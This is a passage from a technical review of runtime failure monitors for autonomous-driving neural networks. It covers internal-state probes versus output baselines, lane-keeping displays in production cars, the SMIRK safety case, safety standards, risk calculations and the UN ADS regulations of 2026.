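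The driving command may also give the baseline an unrealistic advantage. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers usually derive the command from where the car goes next in the recording. The command is "left" or "right" if the car moves more than two metres to that side within the next three seconds, and "straight" otherwise. If the audit used these commands, its baseline had a hint about the path that defines the error. In a real car, the command would come from the navigation system, which cannot predict that the driver is about to swerve around a parked van.

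### Two failures that the planned path does not define

Advani and colleagues knew that their comparison might be circular, because the planned path is both an input to the baseline monitor and half of the error it has to predict. They therefore added two kinds of failure that depend on information the baseline does not receive. A plan fails on clearance if it would bring the car within a metre of where another road user actually went, which happened in 12.8 per cent of frames. It fails on boundary contact if it would take the car over the edge of the road when the human driver stayed clear of it, which happened in 15.3 per cent.

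Boundary contact is the more convincing of the two tests because motion predicts the road's edge less reliably than it predicts the driver's path. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the planner without cameras hit the boundary in 2.93 per cent of cases, compared with 1.59 per cent for a version of UniAD that also used motion. Still, the baseline monitor scored 0.818 and the internal state 0.780, and adding the internal state to the baseline did not help.

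On clearance, the internal state and the baseline scored practically the same, at 0.705 and 0.703. The comparison doesn't show whether they catch the same failures, because it has no score for the two combined.

Xiong and colleagues' results also suggest that the audit's probes missed something here. They predicted a similar failure, also for VAD on nuScenes, and reached 0.851 from internal vectors alone. Their definition of failure was somewhat different and marked 7.7 per cent of samples as failures, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. When Advani and colleagues tried the vectors of individual road users, they used the 32 that VAD was most confident about and scored 0.697. RiskMonitor used 100 and averaged the predictions of four trained networks. The audit's clearance result is therefore weak evidence against internal access.

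RiskMonitor-G adds predicted distances to a monitor that already has internal vectors, which in effect reverses the audit's third test. The interval for the resulting gain in AUROC on VAD was 2.9 to 8.3 percentage points. VAD's predictions about road users are also outputs, but the audit's baseline did not include them. Including them might have made the baseline even harder for the internal state to improve on.

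### Turns and straight roads

The high scores for heading are misleading. VAD's heading is rarely wrong on a straight road and often wrong in a turn, so a monitor can score well merely by recognising turns.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 frames show straight driving, with 20 failures, and 200 show turns, with 80 failures. A monitor that gives every turn the same high score and every straight road the same low score ranks 80 of the 100 failures high, but only 120 of the 900 normal frames. Its AUROC is 0.83, counting ties as half, but it cannot separate the turns with failures from the turns without them.

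Something similar happened in the audit, where the driving command alone, which says only left, right or straight, reached 0.795. On strongly curved paths, where most heading failures occur, every monitor was close to guessing. The problem was milder for sideways errors, which occurred in 24.7 per cent of frames on nearly straight paths and 52.5 per cent on strongly curved ones. On the strongly curved paths, the best monitor reached only about 0.70 for these errors. Neither internal states nor outputs gave much warning of errors on turns, so a manufacturer should report results for turns separately.

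### Why the data-processing argument still holds

The audit's baseline could beat the internal state without violating the data-processing inequality, because it also had the car's motion and the command.

The drop from 0.924 to 0.917 may come from overfitting, because extra inputs give the monitor more weights to train. The first layer of the monitor for VAD has 128 units, so it needs about 3,100 weights for 24 inputs and about 68,600 for 536. With more weights, the monitor can more easily fit coincidences in the training drives that do not recur on other roads. The drop is small enough that it could also be chance. Either way, the audit measured what information small trained monitors could use, which may be less than the planning state holds.

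### The audit and the closed-loop probe

The probe built by Liang and colleagues scored 0.853 on VAD, against 0.810 for the best output-based method. This result is compatible with the audit's findings because the two experiments had different prediction targets and baselines. Liang and colleagues predicted crashes and traffic violations in a closed-loop simulator, while the audit predicted poor plans in open-loop recordings. Liang and colleagues also compared their probe with methods that followed fixed rules, whereas the audit's baseline learned from the same labelled examples as its probe.

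Closed-loop testing can also make the car's speed less useful for detecting planning errors. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out that open-loop tests judge a planner in situations from recorded drives, while closed-loop tests judge it in situations its own decisions have created. If VAD plans too low a speed on a recorded drive, a monitor can detect the mistake by comparing the plan with the human driver's higher speed. In the simulator, the car has already slowed down, so its speed agrees with the plan and the same comparison detects nothing wrong. The audit's baseline would lose much of its advantage, and internal states might then add more than they did on nuScenes.

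However, another test by Liang and colleagues suggests that much of their probe's signal lies close to the planned path. When they deleted the ego vectors from the finished probe for DriveTransformer, its AUROC on new routes fell from 0.807 to 0.716. Deleting the map vectors instead lowered it only to 0.804.

Besides being open-loop, the audit is limited to two networks. Its lane test excludes lanes that LaneSegNet missed entirely or predicted where none existed, as well as frames in which no predicted lane matched a true one. Its monitors were small, although a more elaborate one, trained to correct the output monitor's mistakes using internal features, brought no resolved gain either. The audit also does not measure how long before a failure an alarm would come. Advani and colleagues have released their failure labels for 61,432 samples, so other researchers can test stronger monitors on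 the same frames.

### The experiment that would decide

The deciding experiment would run the audit's comparison in Liang and colleagues' simulator. VAD would drive the Bench2Drive routes, and the labels would be the collisions and violations that followed. One monitor would learn from the planned path, the controls, the car's motion, the command and VAD's predictions about road users and the map, all over the last few seconds. A second would learn from the same inputs plus the internal vectors. Researchers would train and tune both with equal effort and compare them at the same number of separate alarms per hour. The experiment would show that internal access helps if the second monitor caught more failures and a bootstrap over whole routes gave an interval for the difference entirely above zero.

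Such a test needs many more failures than existing tests provide. Even if all 44 of Liang and colleagues' test routes had produced a failure, a recall of 70 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and halving that margin would take four times as many failures.

The test should also include unfamiliar conditions, because internal states may matter most there. In *Tri-Info*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predicted robot failures from how varied the robot's recent actions were, how predictable each action was from the last, and how closely the actions matched what the robot observed. They computed these measures first from the robots' internal states, then from executed actions and joint positions, which an outsider can record. On familiar robots and tasks, balanced accuracy (which weights failures and successes equally) was 0.881 with internal states and 0.880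 without. When they moved the detector to a different control network or from simulation to a real robot, balanced accuracy averaged 0.865 with internal states and 0.794 without.

This experiment replaced the external signals with internal ones, and a mixture of the two did worse than either alone in the move to a real robot. Its setting is also very different from road traffic. But it suggests that a test on familiar routes alone could miss a benefit of internal access that appears in new towns, in unusual weather or after a software update.

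## What lane-keeping systems in production cars tell the driver

Researchers cannot run that experiment on most cars people buy, because manufacturers do not give them access to the networks, but they can study what the car shows its driver. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied lane keeping assist, which finds the lane with a camera and steers or warns when the car drifts. They compared the dashboard's lane display with other evidence about the road over 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of driving in 13 Toyota, Lexus, Hyundai and Honda models. The display still showed the lane as detected in about half of the seconds when the markings were probably hard to see.

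### Grey lines and white lines

In a Toyota, the lane lines on the dashboard are grey when the system does not detect the lane and white when it does, according to Toyota's *LDA (Lane Departure Alert)*. Hyundai's *Lane Keeping Assist Operation* describes the same colour change. In a Honda, white lines appear once the system detects the lane and turn green when it begins to steer, according to Honda's *Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS)*.

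A white lane display does not always mean that the camera has found painted lines. Hyundai's display also turns white for a road edge, and Toyota's system can follow the boundary between asphalt and grass. A separate Toyota function, described in Toyota's *LTA (Lane Tracing Assist)*, can steer by the path of surrounding vehicles when the lines are hard to see, and its lane display is green whenever it operates. In an older Lexus manual, the "not detected" symbol can mean either that the markings are unrecognised or that the system has temporarily switched off.

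### Three signals recorded from outside

A car's computers exchange messages over a shared line, the controller area network (CAN) bus. These messages include the lane status and the driver's steering torque, but not the neural network's activations. For *OpenLKA*, Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) recorded this traffic in rental cars around Tampa, Florida, and added drives from volunteers elsewhere. They had to reverse-engineer many of the messages. Behind each rental car's windscreen, they mounted the device that runs openpilot and set it to record without steering.

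From these recordings, Yang and colleagues took three yes-or-no signals for each second:

- whether the car's lane status was "not detected";
- whether openpilot's confidence in the lane line was below 0.5;
- whether, within the next three seconds, the driver turned the wheel with a force that the vehicle's log exceeds only 5 per cent of the time.

None of the three signals reliably shows whether the lane markings are degraded. Openpilot's network can fail where the car's own network succeeds, and drivers turn the wheel hard for many reasons. There is also no correct label for each second, because the visibility of a marking varies continuously with wear, light and weather. Yang and colleagues therefore treated the signals as three imperfect indicators of a hidden condition with two states, degraded or not degraded.

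### How agreement reveals reliability

A latent-class model estimates how reliable each signal is from how often the signals agree. Suppose signals A, B and C are each right equally often whether or not the markings are degraded. A and B agree in 74 per cent of seconds, A and C in 62 per cent, and B and C in 66 per cent. Two signals agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if $a$ and $b$ are the accuracies of A and B,

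$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (2a - 1)(2b - 1).$$

The left side is 0.48 for A and B, 0.24 for A and C, and 0.32 for B and C. Multiplying the first two values and dividing by the third leaves only A's accuracy:

$$(2a-1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.24}{0.32} = 0.36.$$

If A does better than chance, it is right 80 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, B is right 90 per cent of the time and C 70 per cent, although nobody knows the true condition in any single second.

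The method requires the signals' errors to be independent. If the same glare causes errors in both A and B, they agree more often, and the method overestimates the accuracy of both.

The model that Yang and colleagues used gives each signal $k$ two rates. Its sensitivity $Se_k$ is the share of degraded seconds in which it indicates trouble, and its specificity $Sp_k$ is the share of other seconds in which it does not. In a degraded second, signal $k$ gives its reading with probability $d_k$, which is $Se_k$ if the reading indicates trouble and $1-Se_k$ if it does not. In any other second, the probability is $g_k$, which is $1-Sp_k$ if the reading indicates trouble and $Sp_k$ if it does not. With $\pi$ as the share of degraded seconds, the expected share of seconds with a given combination of three readings is

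$$\pi\, d_1 d_2 d_3 + (1-\pi)\, g_1 g_2 g_3.$$

A program searches for the rates that best reproduce the observed shares of all eight combinations. Those shares add up to 1, so any seven of them determine the eighth. The model also has seven unknowns, which leaves no spare data to check whether the errors are independent.

Suppose, as a typical case, that the display shows the lane as detected, openpilot's confidence is low and the driver does not steer hard. With the published estimates, the model gives $0.13 \times 0.53 \times 0.80 \times 0.71$, or 3.9 per cent of all seconds, for this combination with degraded markings. For the same combination without degraded markings, it gives $0.87 \times 0.84 \times 0.01 \times 0.94$, or 0.7 per cent. If the model is right, the markings were therefore degraded in about 85 per cent of such cases.

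### What the displays missed

Across all models, the display showed "not detected" in 47 per cent of degraded seconds (95 per cent interval 34 to 62). In the table, an episode is a period of at least two seconds in which openpilot's confidence stays low. A silent second is one in which openpilot's confidence is low but the display shows the lane as detected.

| | All | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
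|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 13 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Seconds of driving | 39,800 | 16,605 | 18,744 | 4,451 |
| Degraded seconds shown as not detected | 47% | 46% | 44% | 79% |
| Other seconds shown as detected | 84% | 75% | 89% | 98% |
| Episodes with no "not detected" report | 50% | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Silent seconds per hour | 216 | 271 | 209 | 37 |

When the display reported a problem during an episode, it usually did so in the first second. Some of these prompt reports may be coincidence, especially in Toyotas, which showed "not detected" in a quarter of the seconds that were not degraded.

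The display also depended more on the car than on the road. A statistical model given only the vehicle model could predict "not detected" with an AUROC of 0.73, and adding the markings, light, traffic, speed and bends raised this only to 0.80. Hyundai's display showed "not detected" more often on faded markings than on clear ones (23 per cent of seconds against 14), but Toyota's showed it less often (21 against 31). Toyota's display lost the lane about as often on faded markings as on clear ones but seemed to recover it about 1.6 times as fast on faded ones. That is enough to explain the lower share, though the difference in recovery could be due to chance.

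Honda's good result comes from one model, with less than a minute of silent driving. The makes also send different signals on the bus. Toyota and Lexus send a display code, Hyundai sends a confidence level from 0 to 3, and Honda sends a continuous probability, to which Yang and colleagues apply a threshold of 0.5. Honda's dashboard may use a different threshold, so the 79 per cent may describe the car's lane detection better than what the driver saw. The meaning of Toyota's code 2 is also in some doubt. Yang and colleagues count it as "not detected", but *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes level 2 in the same dataset as an ambiguous or blurred detection. The cars also drove on different roads, so the table is not a fair ranking of manufacturers.

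### Openpilot as the yardstick

The hidden condition closely matched openpilot's own confidence, which was low in 80 per cent of the seconds that the model classed as degraded and in only 1 per cent of the others. In a direct count, the display showed "not detected" in 1,818 of 4,054 low-confidence seconds (45 per cent), almost the same result as the model's. Yang and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the result does not depend on the steering signal. The agreement also means the study largely measures how well the cars' displays agree with another neural network.

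Glare or worn paint may mislead both cameras at once, so Yang and colleagues refitted the model assuming several strengths of correlation between the display's errors and openpilot's. The estimate fell from 47 per cent to between 39 and 45 per cent, which suggests that the main figure, if anything, overstates how well the displays perform.

Yang and colleagues did not vary the link between openpilot and the driver in this way, although openpilot tends to be less confident on sharper bends and drivers steer harder there. Hard steering was about four times as likely after a silent second as after one in which both systems detected the lane, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the bends ahead. The model may therefore have classed some seconds as degraded because the car was turning, even if the markings were clear.

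The recordings also come from difficult driving, because Wang, Wang and colleagues selected clips in which the car strayed more than 0.25 metres from the lane centre or the system disengaged. The figure of 216 silent seconds an hour is therefore not an estimate for an ordinary commute.

### Silent seconds with nobody steering

The system's silence does little harm if the driver is already steering. To judge whether the driver was, Yang and colleagues compared the average torque on the wheel over the three seconds after each silent second with the vehicle's median. By that test, the driver was in control in 78 per cent of silent seconds, mostly in sharp turns at low speed.

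In the other 22 per cent, or 48 seconds an hour, the car moved about more in its lane. The median standard deviation of its sideways position over the next three seconds was 12.2 centimetres, compared with 4.2 when both systems detected the lane and the driver was also not in control. After adjusting for speed, bends and vehicle model, the difference was 5.4 centimetres, or about 60 per cent. The car's sideways position varied by more than half a metre within three seconds in 46 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent of the comparison cases.

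These figures come from 500 seconds of driving, and the lane position is also openpilot's estimate. When openpilot's confidence in the lane lines is low, that estimate may wobble even if the car is driving straight. Yang and colleagues point out that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, where the readings should be best. But openpilot's confidence is by definition low in every silent second, so this check only partly answers the objection. The team proposes repeating the measurement with precise satellite positioning and a lane map.

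It is also uncertain how often the car was steering. Toyota's logs record this directly and support the torque test, because torque was mostly between 17 and 79 units when the system steered and between 85 and 189 when it did not. But the median speed in these seconds was only 36 kilometres an hour. According to the manuals, Toyota's lane departure function normally starts at about 50, Hyundai's lane keeping at 60 and Honda's at 72. Toyota's tracing function can help in traffic jams, and the models in the study may have different minimum speeds. Still, in some of these seconds the driver may have been holding the wheel lightly on a straight street.

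When the system is steering, a driver who gets no warning has to notice the problem unaided. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which drivers busy with another task reacted more slowly and strayed from the lane more often after lane keeping failed silently. In the paper's own simulator study with 48 drivers, boxes drawn around the objects the car had detected improved drivers' awareness of the situation most. A missing box was a useful clue in that study because the boxes always matched what the simulated car had detected. Yang and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether drivers can rely on production displays in the same way.

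### Failed detection or a withheld warning

There are several possible reasons why the car's display gave no warning during a second in which openpilot did not find the lane. The car's network may have had low confidence in the lane while the display software kept the lines white, perhaps to avoid flicker or nuisance alerts. The network may also have been confident but wrong, or it may have correctly found a lane or road edge that openpilot missed, so no warning was needed. The study shows that the display did not match the probable state of the road, but not which of these explanations applies.

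In March 2026, NHTSA stepped up its inquiry into 3.2 million Teslas with the Full Self-Driving assistance system, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). These cars have a runtime monitor that is supposed to detect when conditions such as glare or dust impair the cameras. In the nine crashes under review, one of them fatal, the monitor did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's own analysis found that an updated monitor might have made a difference in three of them. For some further crashes, NHTSA's report, as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, does not establish whether the system failed to detect the impairment or failed to alert the driver in time. A missed detection calls for a better monitor, while a late alert may need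 only a different threshold.

Recording the network's lane confidence alongside the displayed status would show whether the display had withheld a warning. Such a value often exists already. Mobileye (2024) states that a retrofit warning device, which was not part of the study, switches off lane warnings when the confidence in at least one marking falls below 2. The device's standard output omits that confidence and reports only that the warning is unavailable, a message that low speed also produces. A production car can transmit a finer value, as Honda does by sending a probability over the bus.

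If the recorded confidence was high, someone would still have to check the video to see whether the car or openpilot was right. Meanwhile, regulators can repeat Yang and colleagues' comparison without a manufacturer's help, at least for cars whose bus messages they can decode. A test of an ADS would instead have to compare the system's confidence in the lane with whether it slowed down or prompted the driver to take over.

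Lane confidence is an output, so a manufacturer could disclose it without exposing any activations. The confidence value would not reveal when the network was confident but wrong. A monitor of internal states might help in those cases, but the study does not estimate how common they are.

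## A safety case for a network with a monitor

A manufacturer that adds a monitor to a driving network has to show that the car is safer with it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a pedestrian recognition component guarded by a monitor. The monitor checks camera images rather than the network's internal states. It removed nearly all false detections but also rejected many correct ones.

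### From the top claim to the monitor

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. It assists a driver on country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a detection network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If the network finds one and the monitor accepts the detection, the car brakes with full force.

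The main part of the monitor is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. It compresses the part of the image around the detected pedestrian to 1,024 numbers, then reconstructs it. The autoencoder reproduces familiar images almost unchanged but distorts unfamiliar ones, so the monitor rejects the detection if the distortion exceeds a threshold. After one rejection, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter.

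The top claim of the safety case is that the component meets its safety requirements under the stated driving conditions. The requirements come from two hazards. Failing to detect a pedestrian carries a high risk of death, but the driver can still brake. Needless braking can also be fatal, and Borg and colleagues judge that the driver could not counteract it.

The argument then divides into development and operation. One development claim is that the component recognises pedestrians. Another, which the monitor supports, is that it rejects objects unlike its training data. For operation, the claim is that SMIRK watches sufficiently for erroneous inputs and outputs and responds acceptably to them. The acceptable response is to refrain from braking and leave the driver in control.

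This monitor protects only against needless braking. It runs after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it cannot catch pedestrians the detector missed. Each time it wrongly rejects a correct detection, the system misses a real pedestrian.

### What the monitor's tests showed

Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The table compares the detector alone with the detector and monitor together.

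| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector would have exceeded the limit on false detections without the monitor. The monitor left only 23 false detections within 80 metres, and these were real pedestrians that the detector had outlined inaccurately. But the monitor also rejected 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres, which raised the number of misses at that range from 165 to 2,927.

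One of the limits is also in doubt. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of five-frame sequences, but the results use a limit of 3 per cent. The measured rate of 2.3 per cent meets the 3 per cent limit but not the written requirement.

The test images showed a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, and the worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 rejections. The training images had shown three other adults in casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably rejected the worker because his clothes differed from theirs. If he appeared in about a third of the close images, as the design of the dataset implies, the monitor made SMIRK miss him in about 8 per cent of those images. That exceeds the 7 per cent limit, which the component meets only on average. Borg and colleagues analyse the results for children in detail but do not discuss the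 worker.

Borg and colleagues also tested the whole SMIRK system in closed loop. It braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. In 13 further scenarios, SMIRK never braked for a cone, cube or other simple shape. Repeating all 38 scenarios with small random changes gave the same verdicts. But with only 26 runs on simple shapes, the true rate of needless braking could still be as high as about 11 per cent. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator offers little variety in objects that are not pedestrians.

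The monitor's input determines which claims it can support. An early version took the whole image as input and showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not detect the simple shapes. The final version uses only the area around the detection and can reject the shapes. Its results were too unreliable within 10 metres of the car, so SMIRK switches it off at that range.

### If the monitor read the network's internal state

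A monitor of the detector's internal state could run even when the detector finds nobody, so it could support the claim about missed pedestrians, which SMIRK's monitor cannot. Zimmermann and colleagues built a monitor of this type. Their detector found 64.3 per cent of people in everyday photographs, and 84.5 per cent in the images that the monitor accepted, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The improvement comes from setting aside doubtful images, which the car still needs a safe way to handle.

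SMIRK's present response, which is not to brake, makes sense when the monitor flags a pedestrian detection as possibly false, but it would not work when the monitor flags that the detector may have missed a pedestrian. If the car braked instead, each false alarm would cause needless braking. If it warned the driver four seconds before impact, a driver who took 2.5 seconds to react would have 1.5 seconds left. However, the radar would trigger SMIRK's monitor only when something was in the way, so there would be far fewer occasions for false alarms than with a monitor that runs all the time.

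The safety case would also need new data. In the verification tests, the detector alone missed only 210 of about 152,000 pedestrians within 80 metres, so there would be few examples for training a probe. The 165 misses within 50 metres also seem to be pedestrians partly outside the camera's view, since the counts for the two groups are identical. A probe trained on such cases might learn only to detect that an object is at the edge of the image, which the monitor could get directly from the radar. The evidence should therefore compare results with and without internal states, as Advani and colleagues did.

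Results from other networks would only weakly support a safety case. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026), a study outside driving, analyses how activations change across a network's layers. Its monitor reached an average AUROC of 0.79, with a spread of 0.25 either way, compared with 0.50 to 0.55 for confidence scores. Because the monitor's results varied this much, a manufacturer would have to test it on its own network.

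The monitor itself is software that can fail. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, propose testing monitors on artificially altered inputs, which is easier than testing the network on every plausible input. These tests can show whether a monitor recognises unfamiliar images but, as Guérin and colleagues found, not whether it catches the network's mistakes. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also recommend keeping logs during operation so that engineers can study the failures a monitor missed.

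### What the standards ask for

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training, independent verification and deployment. Each of the last five ends with its own argument, and the process produces 34 documents, datasets and other items. Borg and colleagues list no item that is specifically a record of internal signals. Such a record could form part of the test results or of the log of erroneous behaviour, in which Borg and colleagues noted the monitor's weakness at close range.

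ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian in low sun. It provides a general framework for arguing that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Borg and colleagues used its process to identify SMIRK's hazards, and used AMLAS to organise the evidence about the network. The 2022 edition is still current, and ISO had a working draft of its successor in July 2026.

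ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is more specific to neural networks. It calls for an assurance argument tailored to each project, because uses of AI vary too widely and change too fast for detailed common requirements. It also covers AI used as a safety mechanism, so a learned monitor with its own safety requirements needs an assurance argument, as the driving network does. The trade publication All About Industries lists runtime safeguards and operational monitoring among the possible evidence for such an argument. In February 2026, ISO marked the document for revision.

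UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, likewise centres on a safety case and leaves the choice of technology to the developer.

Internal signals do not appear in the published scope of either ISO document or in the section headings of ISO/PAS 8800. ISO states that ISO/PAS 8800 does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. A manufacturer can therefore offer internal monitoring as evidence but must justify its value without a common benchmark.

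### How much risk remains

A hypothetical example shows what a monitor could contribute. Suppose a network has $\lambda = 1$ dangerous failure per 1,000 hours. The monitor catches a share $c = 0.70$ of these failures in time, and the safe stop that follows works in a share $s = 0.99$ of cases. The number of failures left per 1,000 hours is

$$\lambda(1 - cs) = 1 - 0.70 \times 0.99 \approx 0.31.$$

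If the monitor catches only half of the failures, about 0.51 remain. A stop that never failed would reduce the 0.31 only to 0.30, so improving the monitor matters much more here than improving the stop.

Needless stops also add risk. Suppose one in 1,000 of them causes an event as serious as an unhandled failure. The table gives the number of dangerous events per 1,000 hours for several hypothetical monitors.

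| Failures caught | Needless stops per 1,000 hours | Failures left | Events from needless stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 1,000 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 70% | 500 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

At one needless stop an hour, the car is more dangerous with the monitor than without it. The safest monitor in the table catches fewer failures but rarely stops the car needlessly. Measured false alarm rates are far higher than any in the table. RiskMonitor-G, at its stricter setting, gave one false alarm every two minutes, or 30,000 per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a monitor that catches half the failures would be worthwhile only if fewer than one needless stop in 60,000 ended badly. A milder response, such as slowing slightly, would make false alarms less dangerous but might also prevent fewer crashes.

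The 70 per cent figure would be hard to establish. Measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 320 failures, which at one failure per 1,000 hours means some 320,000 hours of driving. Most of the evidence would have to come from simulation, and the manufacturer would have to argue that simulated failures resemble real ones.

### When the network and its monitor fail together

The calculation assumes that the stop works as well after a network failure as at any other time. If low sun has blinded the camera and the stopping manoeuvre also relies on it, the 99 per cent figure no longer applies. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats both a system and its safeguard.

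Adding more monitors of the same type helps less than it seems to. Suppose two monitors each catch 70 per cent of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss only 9 per cent. But if the camera image lacks the information needed to detect a fifth of all failures, neither monitor can catch those, and each must catch 87.5 per cent of the rest to reach 70 per cent overall. Even if their misses among the rest are independent, both monitors then miss about 21 per cent of all failures, and almost all of these are failures that neither could detect.

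SMIRK's monitor uses the same camera as the detector and was trained on the same few simulated pedestrians, but it processes the pixels separately. A monitor of the detector's internal state would also depend on the detector's features. If glare makes an early layer lose a pedestrian, later layers may contain no trace of the person. Reading the internal state can reveal a masked failure, but it makes the monitor less independent of the network.

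Manufacturers can reduce this dependence with a separate sensor. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a Volkswagen ID.3 fitted with two detection networks, one for camera images and one for lidar. A monitor compares the objects they find within a zone around the car that changes with its speed and steering. In a car park, the researchers stuck a poster of a car on a box. The camera network reported a truck, the lidar network reported no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. A monitor that read only the camera network's internal state would have had no lidar result to compare with the camera network's.

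Checks on outputs can also help. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor that checks a pedestrian detector against a written specification. In 100 difficult simulated runs, the detector failed its safety requirement 31 times without warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one run, low sun made the detector lose a clearly visible pedestrian for 12 frames. In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the specification did not cover that mistake. The monitor gave no false alarms in 100 normal runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent of runs.

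A separately trained network adds another form of diversity. Zimmermann and colleagues use one, but it receives the same camera image as the detector, so it cannot recover what the camera failed to record. Using lidar for the second network avoids that problem, but two networks trained on similar scenes may still both fail to recognise a person lying in the road. A safety case should therefore report how often the network and monitor fail on the same cases, as well as how often each fails.

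### What the car does after an alarm

In SMIRK, a driver is always there to take over, but an ADS needs its own response, and Aslam and colleagues propose several for different problems. If one detection network disagrees with the majority, the car ignores it and continues with the others. If the scene is unlike the training data, the car switches to a simpler program that groups lidar points and matches them to fixed shapes, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. It can then drive on with restrictions or come to a controlled stop. If the car cannot resolve the problem, a remote operator can change its driving mode, stop it, steer it or send someone to help.

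The road tests covered only part of this plan. They used two networks, so when the networks disagreed, the system could not determine which was wrong and stopped the car. The car also stopped when a second monitor, which detects unfamiliar scenes, flagged a person lying in its path. After the researchers retrained the system with the recorded scene, it recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. The researchers have not yet validated the switch to the simpler program, and they report no error rates. The simpler program might not recognise the lying person either, because a body on the ground does not match the shape it uses to identify pedestrians, though it might still detect an obstacle.

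Stopping for every detection error would make a car almost unusable, and many errors are harmless, such as missing a parked car far from the planned path. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues trained a network called SPARQ to judge whether an error endangers the current plan and to choose a safer plan if it does. In recorded scenes from Las Vegas, they hid one road user from the planner. SPARQ received that road user's position and speed and rated the plan as safe, risky or critical.

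SPARQ identified 92 per cent of the critical plans, and 72 per cent of its critical ratings were correct. A more cautious method rejects any plan that crosses the area the hidden vehicle could reach. When it assumed that this vehicle keeps a constant speed, it also identified 92 per cent of the critical plans, but only 35 per cent of its critical ratings were correct. When it allowed for braking and acceleration, the figures were 99 and 30 per cent. SPARQ rates about 256 plans in 0.024 seconds, so the car can quickly switch to another plan. In one example it recommended a lane change, and in another, leaving the road briefly to get round the hidden vehicle. The more cautious method accepted only a complete stop in both cases. The test judged ratings by a planner's scoring rules applied to recorded scenes, so the results do not show how often SPARQ would prevent a crash in traffic.

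SPARQ also depends on another monitor to find the missed road user and estimate its position and speed. Liang and colleagues' probe gives one risk score for the whole scene, and Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor indicates only whether to trust an image, so neither could supply this information. Until an internal-state monitor can also locate the danger, the car can respond to its alarm only with general precautions such as slowing down or stopping, which makes it hard to avoid doing so needlessly when the alarm is false.

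## The UN rules on automated driving systems of June 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted common rules for ADS in June 2026. The official announcement dates from 24 June, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers that want to sell an ADS in Europe or Japan will probably soon need approval under these rules, which also cover how a car handles its own failures. No published summary of the rules mentions signals from inside a neural network, but several provisions are broad enough for a manufacturer to meet them using such signals.

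### One set of requirements in two legal forms

WP.29 adopted the requirements in two forms because its members belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under the 1958 Agreement, which the EU, Japan, South Korea and other type-approval countries use. The regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under the 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. The GTR is a template, and each country decides whether and how to put it into national law (Inside Global Tech, 2026).

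Regulation No. 185 consists of the proposal WP.29/2026/137 and a list of late changes, WP.29-199-07. Most of these late changes are editorial, but some affect fallback and data recording, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules. GTR No. 26 comes from the proposal WP.29/2026/139. Section 6 of the regulation, on the system, corresponds to section 4 of the GTR, and section 7, on the manufacturer, to section 5. Section 8 of the regulation covers how authorities assess compliance.

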